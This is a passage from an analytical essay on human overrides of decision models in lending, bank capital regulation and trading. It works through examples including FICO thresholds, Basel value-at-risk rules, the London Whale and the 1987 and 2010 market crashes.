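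The slider clearly helped only with private companies that had no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider had more trouble getting paid. They may have accepted this to win business, since their total orders grew much more than other suppliers' did. Two months is a short time to judge a loan, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare.

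According to slides for *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, made all the loan decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI model then made them all until the middle of 2023, when the company gave the decisions back to loan officers, with the AI as their adviser. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that the loan officers added more profit, beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned, when decisions drew on more soft information, and less when their own interests were more likely to get in the way.

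These studies are more consistent than they seem. Overrides helped when people knew something the model did not and had no strong reason to misuse it, and did harm when people had the same information as the model or when their interests differed from their employer's. An organization that wants to keep only the helpful overrides therefore has to distinguish them from the harmful ones, which it cannot do by counting overrides.

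Organizations may be able to improve overrides as well as limit them. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. If this result holds more widely, organizations lose some of the value of human judgement because they don't ask people to use it.

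### Distrust, and a little control

Psychologists have often found that people are too reluctant to trust a model, the reverse of the danger described so far. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people who watch an algorithm make forecasts become less willing to rely on it, even when they see it beat a human forecaster. They lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

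People do not always distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people readily let software recommend films, routes and romantic partners. They also note that companies selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to present it as human, giving the example of Stitch Fix, which picks clothes for its customers.

Organizations can overcome some of people's distrust of a model by giving them a little control over its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which people chose between using their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they did better as a result.

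A right to make small changes may therefore increase a model's real authority. Someone who would otherwise have rejected the model accepts it, adjusts the result a little and feels responsible for the decision. The slider on the lending platform could have had this effect on suppliers who distrusted the model, although Costello and colleagues found that it moved lending further from the recommendations overall. The effect probably depends on whether users were already inclined to follow the model.

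### Who gets the blame

Someone who has done the research and disagrees with the model may still decide that overruling it is too risky. If an override goes badly, everyone can see who made it and what would have happened otherwise, whereas a person who accepts a bad recommendation can say they followed the usual procedure.

Athey and colleagues leave blame out of their theory, but adding a small amount makes a large difference. In the worked example, a worker who has done his research gets 1 from his own favourite and 0.9 from the option the model recommends. If he expects blame for an override, perhaps a reprimand or a lost promotion, to reduce his payoff by more than 0.1, he will accept the recommendation. His research is then useful only when the model recommends nothing, so he works exactly as hard as he would if the model had the formal right to decide. When *E* is 0.8, his effort falls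 from 0.28 to 0.20, and the model's recommendation settles 80 percent of cases instead of 58 percent.

Blame gives workers a reason to defer to a model only if they are blamed more for wrongly overruling it than for accepting a bad recommendation.

Unequal blame is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Grady Little lost his job after going against his club's numbers, whereas Kevin Cash's employers had little basis for accusing him of ignoring theirs. The scouts who graded Carter Stewart's curveball by its spin rate had similar protection. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that a committee may be more willing to approve a difficult loan when it has a score, since its members can point to the score if the borrower defaults. They did not test this separately, and none of the experiments described here varied how much blame people faced.

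People can lose confidence in a model without punishing the person who followed it. A bank may decide that its credit score is poor and replace it, while treating the loan officers who relied on it as having done their jobs. So Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people quickly lose confidence in algorithms need not conflict with the idea that people excuse a model's mistakes, even if a failed recommendation damages the model more than a failed override damages a person.

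Lending makes the inequality worse because only some mistakes are visible. If a loan officer overrules the model to approve someone who then defaults, the bank can trace the bad loan to him, but if he follows the model and rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank will probably never find out. A cautious loan officer will therefore avoid overruling the model in a borrower's favor, even if he is often right when he does. However, the suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment made their largest changes when they raised credit above the recommended amount, which suggests that the inequality was weaker there or that winning sales made up for it.

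### Losing the knack

People who rarely make a decision may also get worse at it. In the worked example, if this loss of skill made research twice as hard, a worker whose model succeeds 80 percent of the time would cut his effort from 0.28 to 0.14, and the model would settle about 69 percent of cases. With less practice, he might then find research even harder. Restoring his confidence or promising not to blame him would not bring back his skill.

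There is less evidence that people lose the skills to oversee a model than that they put in less effort. Dell'Acqua cites Matthew Beane's research on surgical robots as a sign that delegating too much can weaken people's skills. The HBS AI Institute, looking back at Dell'Acqua's experiment, asked whether a very good AI partner slowly erodes the skills needed to oversee it. But the recruiters in the experiment worked for about an hour, which is far too short to find out. A proper test would follow people for years and then test them without the model.

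The Colombian trial suggests that, if anything, committees learned from the scores. At first, they reached a decision much more often when they could see a score. By the third month, they were deciding just as often without one, apparently because they had learned to estimate it themselves. That skill may be the wrong one for oversight, because a committee that has learned to imitate a score will tend to agree with it, even when the score is wrong.

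The problem may be greater for people who never acquire the skill. A young catcher whose coaches signal every pitch from the dugout, as the Marlins' do, gets little practice choosing pitches himself. Nobody would notice his skill declining, because he would never have developed it. If the club later wanted him to use his authority to overrule the coaches, he would have little basis for doing so.

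### Firms that forbid overrides

Some organizations prohibit some overrides instead of waiting for staff to stop making them. The European bank in Berg and colleagues' study did not let its loan officers approve an applicant whom the computer had rejected. Many quantitative investment funds have a similar rule for their traders.

The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies, the firm behind the highly profitable Medallion fund. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, used to say in public talks that nobody at the firm overrode the computer. His reason was that a fund can test a trading system on decades of past prices, but it cannot test how managers would have interfered. Once people start overruling the system, even if their decisions are good, its past results are no longer a reliable guide to how the fund will do.

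A firm that makes thousands of small trades has good reason not to overrule its model, because overrides make the model's own performance harder to measure. Correcting any one trade gains little, and with so many trades the firm can measure that performance precisely. The reason is weaker for a bank making a few large loans, or a manager choosing a pitcher in the last game of a season, because they have much less data for overrides to distort.

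In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative stock funds lost heavily, although the overall market moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy that bought stocks that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. It lost 1.2 percent on Tuesday, August 7, 2.8 percent on Wednesday and 2.9 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.9 percent on Friday. With the borrowing they thought typical of such funds, the three bad days would have cost investors about a quarter of their money.

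Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' actual trades, but they hypothesized that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that its sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then sold too. If they are right, the models missed an important risk, because the past prices they had learned from contained little sign of how many rivals now held the same stocks and how quickly they might all have to sell.

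Simons then overrode the model, which he said his firm never did. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion had lost more than $1 billion within days, and some of Simons's senior colleagues wanted to trust the system. Simons ordered them to reduce the fund's positions because he thought the firm had to survive first and could buy them back later.

Prices recovered soon afterwards, so selling probably cost the fund money. That loss does not by itself make the sale a mistake, because nobody at the firm could know on Thursday that the selling would stop on Friday, and a fund that relies on borrowed money can fail before its model is proved right. Goldman Sachs made the opposite choice with one of its own quantitative funds, which had lost around 30 percent. The bank and outside investors put in $3 billion, which allowed the fund to keep its positions.

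The rule at Renaissance therefore applied to the staff and to ordinary trades, but not to Simons, the founder, when the whole fund was at risk. Unlike most loan officers and baseball managers, he had built the firm, had his wealth in it, and had nobody there who could fire him for being wrong.

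## When outside bodies require a model

Jim Simons could set his firm's trading system aside for a few days because he needed nobody's approval. Most lenders and banks are less free, because people outside the organization also rely on what the model produces. An investor who buys a thousand mortgages wants a credit score for each one. A regulator uses a bank's own estimates of risk to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. Before a bank that lost faith in one of these models could stop using it, it would have to persuade the investor or the regulator to accept something else, and neither has much reason to agree while the bank's rivals still supply the usual number.

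### From rulebooks to scores

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep some of the mortgages they buy and package others into securities for investors. Until the mid-1990s, they controlled the quality of these loans with thick books of guidelines. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes why this worked badly. Lenders graded loans from A down to D but interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A-minus could look much like another's B. Mortgage brokers, who earned commission on completed loans, could alter applicants' credit reports, and Fannie and Freddie kept adding rules to stop them. A former specialist at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, said that eventually a lender who followed every rule would never have made a loan.

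The first attempts at automation, particularly at Fannie Mae, aimed to reproduce human underwriters' decisions. Statistical models soon replaced these systems because the models predicted default itself. Freddie Mac had enough mortgage records to build such a model and could have fed it each applicant's raw credit history. Instead, it used the FICO score, which Fair Isaac had designed for credit cards and small loans. Poon could not establish exactly why, but one clear attraction was that brokers could not edit the score.

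In a July 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders how closely to examine each applicant, according to Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. A basic review was enough for applicants with credit scores above 660. Lenders had to examine the whole credit history of those scoring between 620 and 660, and to do so in particular detail for those below 620. Fannie Mae adopted similar thresholds within months. Industry insiders thought Fannie Mae had no choice, because lenders were sending it loans that met its rules but that Freddie Mac had already turned down.

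Lenders who sold loans to either company had to follow these instructions by contract, or risk a lawsuit or the loss of a very large customer. The two companies also wrote the thresholds into their underwriting software. The software's estimate of risk barely changed between scores of 619 and 620, but a separate layer of rules made it more likely to refer the applicant with 619 to a human underwriter. Lenders also used the software for loans they planned to keep or sell elsewhere, so the thresholds spread well beyond the loans Fannie and Freddie bought.

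Standard & Poor's, an agency that rates securities, helped spread the FICO score further. Companies that built rival underwriting software wanted the agency's approval because it made their customers' loans easier to rate. To get it, they had to supply records of at least 10,000 past loans, plus 1,000 bad ones, and promise not to change the software without telling the agency. Standard & Poor's used FICO scores in its tests, which gave software companies a strong reason to use them too. In 1998, 30 percent of non-prime mortgages, those outside the safest class, had a credit score in their underwriting file, and by 2003 nearly all did.

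Bhide puts more weight on public policy, arguing that American rules favouring credit scores help explain why the United States securitizes many more loans than Europe.

The score also let lenders charge a different price for each level of risk, whereas under the rulebooks an applicant was either acceptable or not. Investors could use the scores to compare the resulting loans. Countrywide, one of the largest lenders, set interest rates using a grid based on the borrower's score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Staff at such a lender had less need to decide whether they trusted an applicant, since they could look up a price for the risk.

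In 2000 Fannie Mae changed its underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter, to assess risk directly from credit records instead of using FICO scores. Lenders still had to submit a score with each loan, which Poon takes as a sign that investors needed it to compare securities.

In November 2025, Fannie Mae stopped requiring a minimum credit score of 620 for new loans assessed by its Desktop Underwriter software (*Selling Guide Updates*, 2025). Its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* says that the company's own models are more comprehensive than a credit score and that it expects the change to have a negligible effect on approvals. But lenders must still supply a credit score from an outside company with every loan they sell to Fannie Mae.

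Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that it set no minimum score, and its software had none until 2008. A score of 620 was originally a threshold for looking more closely at an applicant, but it later became the minimum most borrowers needed to get through the software.

### Two borrowers a point apart

The 620 threshold allowed economists to test whether lenders examined applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) reasoned in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that a borrower with a score of 621 is almost identical to one with 619. But if investors buy the 621 borrower's loan more readily, the lender has less reason to find out anything about that borrower beyond the score.

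"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" covers more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation of income and assets, investors held more than twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below. Borrowers just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was higher by roughly half a percentage point to one point, compared with an average default rate of 5 percent.

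Loans with full documentation had a different threshold, at 600. Twice as many securitized loans fell just above it as just below, but there was no significant difference in defaults. Keys and colleagues concluded that securitization did the most harm where a careful lender could have learned something not in the file.

Bubb and Kaufman accepted that defaults jumped at a credit score of 620 but disputed the reason. Fannie and Freddie had told lenders to examine applicants below that score more closely, so lenders might have done so whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

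A simple model shows why a sensible lender might use such a threshold. Let *x* be the chance that a borrower repays, *s* the chance that an investigation exposes someone who would default, and *c* the cost of investigating, as a share of the loan. If a defaulter repays nothing, investigating is worthwhile when:

(1 − *x*)*s* > *c*, or *x* < 1 − *c*/*s*

Suppose the loan is $100,000, an investigation costs $1,000, and it exposes a quarter of the people who would default. For borrowers with a 5 percent chance of default, it saves an average of $1,250, so it pays for itself. For borrowers with a 3 percent chance, it saves only $750. The lender should therefore investigate anyone whose chance of default is above 4 percent and approve the rest without investigation.

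The investigation removes a quarter of the future defaulters just on the risky side of that line, and about 3 percent of the loans made there go bad. It removes none just on the safe side, where 4 percent go bad. The default rate is therefore higher among the slightly safer borrowers, even if the lender keeps every loan.

The data in the original study covered only loans that lenders had sold, so they could not show whether the share sold rose at 620. In Bubb and Kaufman's data, which also included loans that lenders had kept, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and 660, but the share sold did not.

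*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) argued in reply that this result came from mixing two markets, one in which Fannie and Freddie bought loans and another in which private investors did. In the private market for low-documentation loans, lenders were more likely to sell loans just above 620 than loans just below it, and sold them more than a month sooner. Keys, Piskorski and two colleagues add that one large subprime lender had more self-employed borrowers, whose incomes were probably less steady, just above 620 than just below. The lender recorded who was self-employed but did not tell investors.

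Laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia made it harder to sell loans to private investors. The differences at 620 disappeared while the laws were in force and returned once the states had weakened the laws.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) had already answered an early version of the reply in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. They found that 18 percent of the loans small enough for Fannie and Freddie to buy had passed between those companies and private investors at some point, so the two markets were not really separate. Asking for documents is also part of how a lender screens borrowers, so studying only low-documentation loans could distort the comparison. And the state laws aimed to reduce defaults directly, for example by requiring counselling for some borrowers.

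At one lender in the dispute, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from more than 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 percent. So small a change in sales is unlikely to have caused the rise in defaults. The jump at 620 also kept growing until at least 2010, although the private market had collapsed in 2008.

Bubb and Kaufman explain the threshold's origin more convincingly. Securitization may still be to blame, because a threshold with another origin is a poor test of its effects. The unreported self-employed borrowers also still count against the view that investors had nothing to worry about. A later review, *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017), suggests that the main problem may have been visibly riskier loans that lenders made and sold anyway.

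On either account, the lender's staff had lost some real authority, because a threshold from outside the firm led them to investigate one applicant and approve another who was nearly identical. The two accounts differ only on whether staff were responding to what investors would buy or to what Fannie and Freddie had told them to do.

### How banks' models came to set their own capital

Banks went through a similar change with models they had built themselves. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. JPMorgan did much to popularize VaR by publishing its method in 1994.

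Take a portfolio worth $100 million whose daily returns have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1 percent. If returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on only 1 percent of days. The one-day VaR at 99 percent confidence is then:

$100 million × 1% × 2.33 = $2.33 million

The bank can expect to lose more than its VaR on two or three trading days a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so the loss on one of those days could be $3 million or $50 million.

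At first, VaR was mainly a tool for managers. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, changed its rules on the capital banks hold against trading losses. Its *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* let a bank calculate this capital with its own VaR model if its supervisor approved the model. Other banks had to use a standard method.

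The rules called for VaR over ten days at 99 percent confidence. A common shortcut is to multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which gives $7.37 million in the example. The bank then multiplied its average VaR over the previous 60 trading days by at least three, as a margin for error. If the portfolio's risk stayed the same, the bank would need about $22.1 million of capital.

The committee expected some models to be wrong, so it also required banks to backtest them by comparing each day's result with the model's earlier estimate. A day counted as an exception if the bank lost more than its one-day VaR. The multiplier rose with the number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days.

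| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | $22.1 million |
| 5 | 3.40 | $25.1 million |
| 6 | 3.50 | $25.8 million |
| 7 | 3.65 | $26.9 million |
| 8 | 3.75 | $27.6 million |
| 9 | 3.85 | $28.4 million |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $29.5 million |

Backtesting is good at catching a badly wrong model. If the bank reported half its true VaR, it would have about 30 exceptions a year. But a small understatement is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose the bank reports a one-day VaR of $2.1 million instead of $2.33 million. It can expect four or five exceptions a year, and has a slightly better than even chance of having no more than four. With four or fewer, it needs only $19.9 million of capital and saves $2.2 million compared with reporting honestly. With five, it needs $22.6 million, barely more than if it had reported honestly. A bank with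 a perfectly accurate model still has about an 11 percent chance of five or more exceptions.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a second VaR figure based on a period of severe market stress. In 2016 it decided to replace VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, which under the new rules is the average loss over the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. It revised the rules in 2019.

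For the portfolio above, the one-day expected shortfall is $2.34 million, almost the same as VaR, because the example assumes a normal distribution. The two can differ widely when large losses are rare. If a position loses $50 million on seven days in every 1,000 and nothing on the others, its 99 percent VaR is zero. The worst 25 days include all seven losses, so its expected shortfall is $14 million.

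Under the new rules, banks still use VaR for backtesting, and supervisors approve models one trading desk at a time. The committee's wider reforms also limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models, by setting a floor for their combined result at 72.5 percent of what the standard methods would give.

Countries have been slow to adopt the trading rules. Canada and Japan did so in 2024. The European Union has postponed them twice, most recently to January 2027. Britain also chose January 2027 for most of the rules, and its regulator proposed in 2025 to delay the part on banks' own models until 2028. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, but banks fought it hard, and the regulators had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. In 2026, large banks in the EU and Britain therefore still used VaR to calculate this capital, ten years after the committee had decided to replace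 it.

### What happened to German banks' estimates

The committee later let banks use their own models for ordinary loans as well. Its earlier rules had put loans into a few broad categories, so a bank might need as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for one to a risky company. Under the new rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default, and the lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

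Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to study how tying capital requirements to banks' default estimates affected those estimates. Supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a large bank's capital requirements depended on its estimates for some loans but not others. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups.

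Suppose a company borrows from two large banks, and only the first has approval to use its own model to set the capital it must hold against that kind of loan. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar. In practice, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected required capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

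Across all loans under the new approach, defaults were well above the banks' estimates. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more. Yet they charged higher interest on these loans than on those still under the old approach. This suggests that their staff knew the loans were risky, even though the reported estimates did not reflect the risk.

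The errors were also largest where banks had the most to gain. They were larger for banks that were short of capital, and for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. They were also larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more themselves.

The underestimates were concentrated in new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. But in 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately entered false numbers. Behn and colleagues compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Banks may have learned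 which borrowers looked safer to the model than they were, and lent more to them.

A large bank could have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, which made this very hard for a supervisor to spot. Running so many models was also expensive, so only the largest banks adopted the new approach. They increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the old one. A bank that gave up its models would have lost that advantage, so even an executive who distrusted the models had a reason to keep them.

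### The London Whale

JPMorgan replaced a value-at-risk (VaR) model in 2012 while the old one was constraining its traders. The account below draws on *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and the bank's own *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, both from 2013.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits. A small team there also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader in London, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale.

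At the end of 2011, management wanted the office to reduce the capital its positions required. Selling some of them would have been expensive, so the traders bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

In January, the trades helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for several days. This internal limit worked as intended at first, because the breach went to senior management. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit to $140 million. Staff had told him that a new model was coming and should reduce the investment office's VaR by 44 percent.

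The bank began using the new model at the end of January. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce the risk. They now had room under the limit and kept buying.

According to the bank's report, the trader who asked for the new model thought the old one overstated the risk. The man who built the new model reported to that trader and had never built a VaR model before. A separate review group noticed some problems but approved the model after limited testing. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy figures from one to another by hand.

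One of these spreadsheets was supposed to measure how much a price had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet calculated 10 divided by 210, or 4.8 percent. Every movement therefore looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio seem much less volatile.

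VaR was only one of the limits on the office's trading. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. Another of the bank's models estimated in early 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage," but the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

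In May, JPMorgan went back to the old VaR model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The loss came from the trades, not the spreadsheet mistake, and even the correct VaR was far smaller than the loss. But the new model removed an obstacle to making those trades.

The bank had some legitimate reasons for wanting a new model, including changes to the Basel rules, and the mistake seems to have been an accident. But the people the limit was meant to restrain had started work on the new model, and their superiors knew in advance that it would relax the limit. People were probably slower to check the model's arithmetic than they would have been if it had doubled the reported risk.

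Like the loan officers at the European bank who altered customers' debts, the traders formally kept to a limit but changed the number it depended on. VaR did restrict how much the traders could buy, and they regained some authority over that decision by helping to choose the model.

### The case for a common model

Supporters of these requirements can reasonably reply that inconsistent grades and altered credit reports were worse. Bubb and Kaufman see the spread of the 620 threshold as evidence that Fannie and Freddie could make lenders across the country screen applicants more systematically. Their opponents, Keys and colleagues, also see value in this kind of supervision. They found less scope for careless screening where lenders collected more hard information and buyers monitored them more closely.

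Common measures also make mistakes easier to find. German banks reported risk estimates for the same companies in the same form, which let Behn and colleagues show that the banks had understated risk. A supervisor could make the same comparison. If every bank had relied on its managers' private judgement, nobody outside could have checked whether the managers were too optimistic.

But disclosure to regulators helps only if they act on it. JPMorgan's routine reports to the OCC, its main regulator, disclosed both the VaR breaches and the expected effect of the new model. According to the Senate report, the OCC did not question these disclosures at the time. Closer supervision did not clearly produce better mortgages either. In a sample of 832 loan pools from 2004 to 2007, Keys, Piskorski and their colleagues found that pools of loans made mainly by banks did slightly worse than pools of loans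 made mainly by independent lenders, whom regulators examined much less. They suggest that regulators concentrated on the loans banks kept and paid less attention to the loans banks planned to sell.

The case for a required model is strongest when the people it restrains can't easily change its output. A loan officer can't alter a FICO score, which Fair Isaac's formula calculates from other lenders' records. A bank that estimates its own borrowers' chance of default has far more control over the result, and it can hold less capital if the estimate is low. The Basel Committee's floor of 72.5 percent addresses this problem by relying partly on a cruder method that banks have less freedom to adjust.

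## When decisions become too fast for people

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage firm Knight Capital's own software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Staff had 45 minutes to work out why, whereas JPMorgan's managers had about three months to question the London Whale's growing positions. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for anyone to approve or reject each one.

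When a system makes decisions too fast for people to follow, they control it mainly by setting limits before it starts and by switching it off. Both methods are crude. A limit has to work in situations that the people who set it did not foresee, and switching a system off usually stops its good decisions along with its bad ones.

### From the trading floor to the server

In the 1980s, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had a single dealer, called a specialist, with the right to make the market in it. Making a market means standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. In return, the specialist had to keep trading orderly, using his own money if necessary.

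Electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers by computer. In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) introduced the E-mini, a futures contract traded entirely electronically whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2010, 83 percent of trading on CME Group's exchanges was electronic.

Computers also took over much of the market making. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined E-mini trading by more than 15,000 accounts over four days in May 2010. On the first three days, an average of 15 accounts generated 34 percent of the trading volume. These belonged to high-frequency traders, who buy and sell very often but hold only small positions. Unlike the specialists, they had no duty to keep trading when prices fell. Estimates available to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, typically attributed half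 or more of the 2010 trading volume in American stocks to high-frequency traders.

Fewer people now trade shares by hand. MIT Technology Review reported that Goldman Sachs had 600 traders on its New York desk for American shares in 2000 and two in 2017, and that automated programs and 200 computer engineers had taken over the rest of the work.

### Why a slow firm has to speed up

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. It earns about a cent on each ordinary trade. Then some news makes the share worth $100.10. If a faster trader buys at $100.01 before the market maker can change its price, the market maker loses nine cents, which wipes out the profit from nine ordinary trades.

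Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders normally did 34 percent of the buying at the price sellers were asking. The traders' share rose to 58 percent just before that price went up and fell to 15 percent just afterwards.

A slower market maker can buy faster computers, widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, or leave the business. Putting a person back in charge of each quote would only make the firm easier for faster traders to exploit. Like the baseball club, it cannot drop its model while its rivals keep theirs, but it can lose money within a fraction of a second.

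In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured how long traders had to profit when the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index briefly diverged. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. Faster computers had mostly changed which traders made the profit. They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price, which would make a tiny speed advantage worth much less. This change would have to come from an exchange or a regulator, because no trader could impose it alone.

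### A selling rule that many funds shared

Formulas caused trouble in markets even when people still handled most trades. Pension funds and other large investors used a strategy called portfolio insurance to own shares while avoiding very large losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market, so the fund sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. Most funds did this with index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares.

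The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reported that a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio after prices fell by 10 percent. If a fund held $100 million in shares, a 10 percent fall would leave it with $90 million, and it would then sell $20 million in shares. Another 10 percent fall would cost it $7 million instead of $9 million.

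This works well for one fund, because its sales are too small to affect the market. In the invented example below, many funds follow the rule at once. They sell 2 percent of their original holdings for every 1 percent fall in prices, and each $1 billion of sales pushes prices down by another 0.5 percent. Bad news then lowers prices by 4 percent.

If the funds hold $60 billion in shares, the first fall makes them sell $4.8 billion, which lowers prices by another 2.4 percent. They respond by selling $2.9 billion more, which lowers prices by another 1.4 percent, and so on. If *r* is the further fall that results from each 1 percent fall, then:

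total fall = 4% / (1 − *r*)

Here a 1 percent fall triggers $1.2 billion of sales, which cause a further fall of 0.6 percent. *r* is therefore 0.6, and the total fall is 10 percent.

| Shares held by funds using the rule | Total sales | Total fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.08 billion | 4.04% |
| $30 billion | $3.4 billion | 5.7% |
| $60 billion | $12 billion | 10% |
| $90 billion | $72 billion | 40% |

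Real markets are steadier than this, because lower prices attract buyers. But the example shows how a rule can be safe for each fund that tests it and dangerous once enough funds adopt it. Quantitative funds seem to have had a similar problem in August 2007.

### October 1987

By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. From Wednesday, October 14 to Friday, October 16, poor trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for corporate takeovers helped push the market down by about 10 percent. The Brady Commission calculated that the funds' models called for at least $12 billion of sales by then, but that the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the rest was coming, so they had a reason to sell first and buy back more cheaply later. Over the weekend, one fund's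 adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday.

On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 leading American companies, fell by 22.6 percent. Funds with portfolio insurance sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. One institution also sold shares directly, in 13 batches of almost $100 million each, before stopping at about 2 p.m. These sales were a small fraction of those the models indicated. People had to place the orders, and the resulting delay may have kept the fall from being worse.

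The Brady Commission blamed mechanical selling by a few large institutions and the traders who sold in anticipation of it. Other official investigators disagreed. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, argued that any such cascade was at most a brief, technical adjustment that resulted from the general fall in prices rather than causing it (CFTC, 1988). *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading causes.

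Richard Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that the five where computer-directed trading was common had fallen less, on average, than the others. Portfolio insurance is therefore a poor explanation for the worldwide fall in share prices that month, though it better explains why so much of the American fall came in a few hours.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

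On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. The report by SEC and CFTC staff, summarized in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), treats this order as the trigger for the flash crash.

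The seller had to choose how much human judgement to use. In an earlier sale of this kind, it had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used one algorithm, with a target of selling 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

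- 2:32 p.m.: The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers.
- 2:41–2:44: High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated. The E-mini falls by about 3 percent in four minutes.
- 2:45:13–2:45:27: High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent.
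- 2:45:28: The CME's computers pause trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to recover.
- About 2:51: The algorithm finishes selling while prices are rising quickly.

The algorithm used volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. That is usually reasonable, but here much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. A human trader might have noticed that the price was collapsing and waited, but the seller had not set the algorithm to take price into account.

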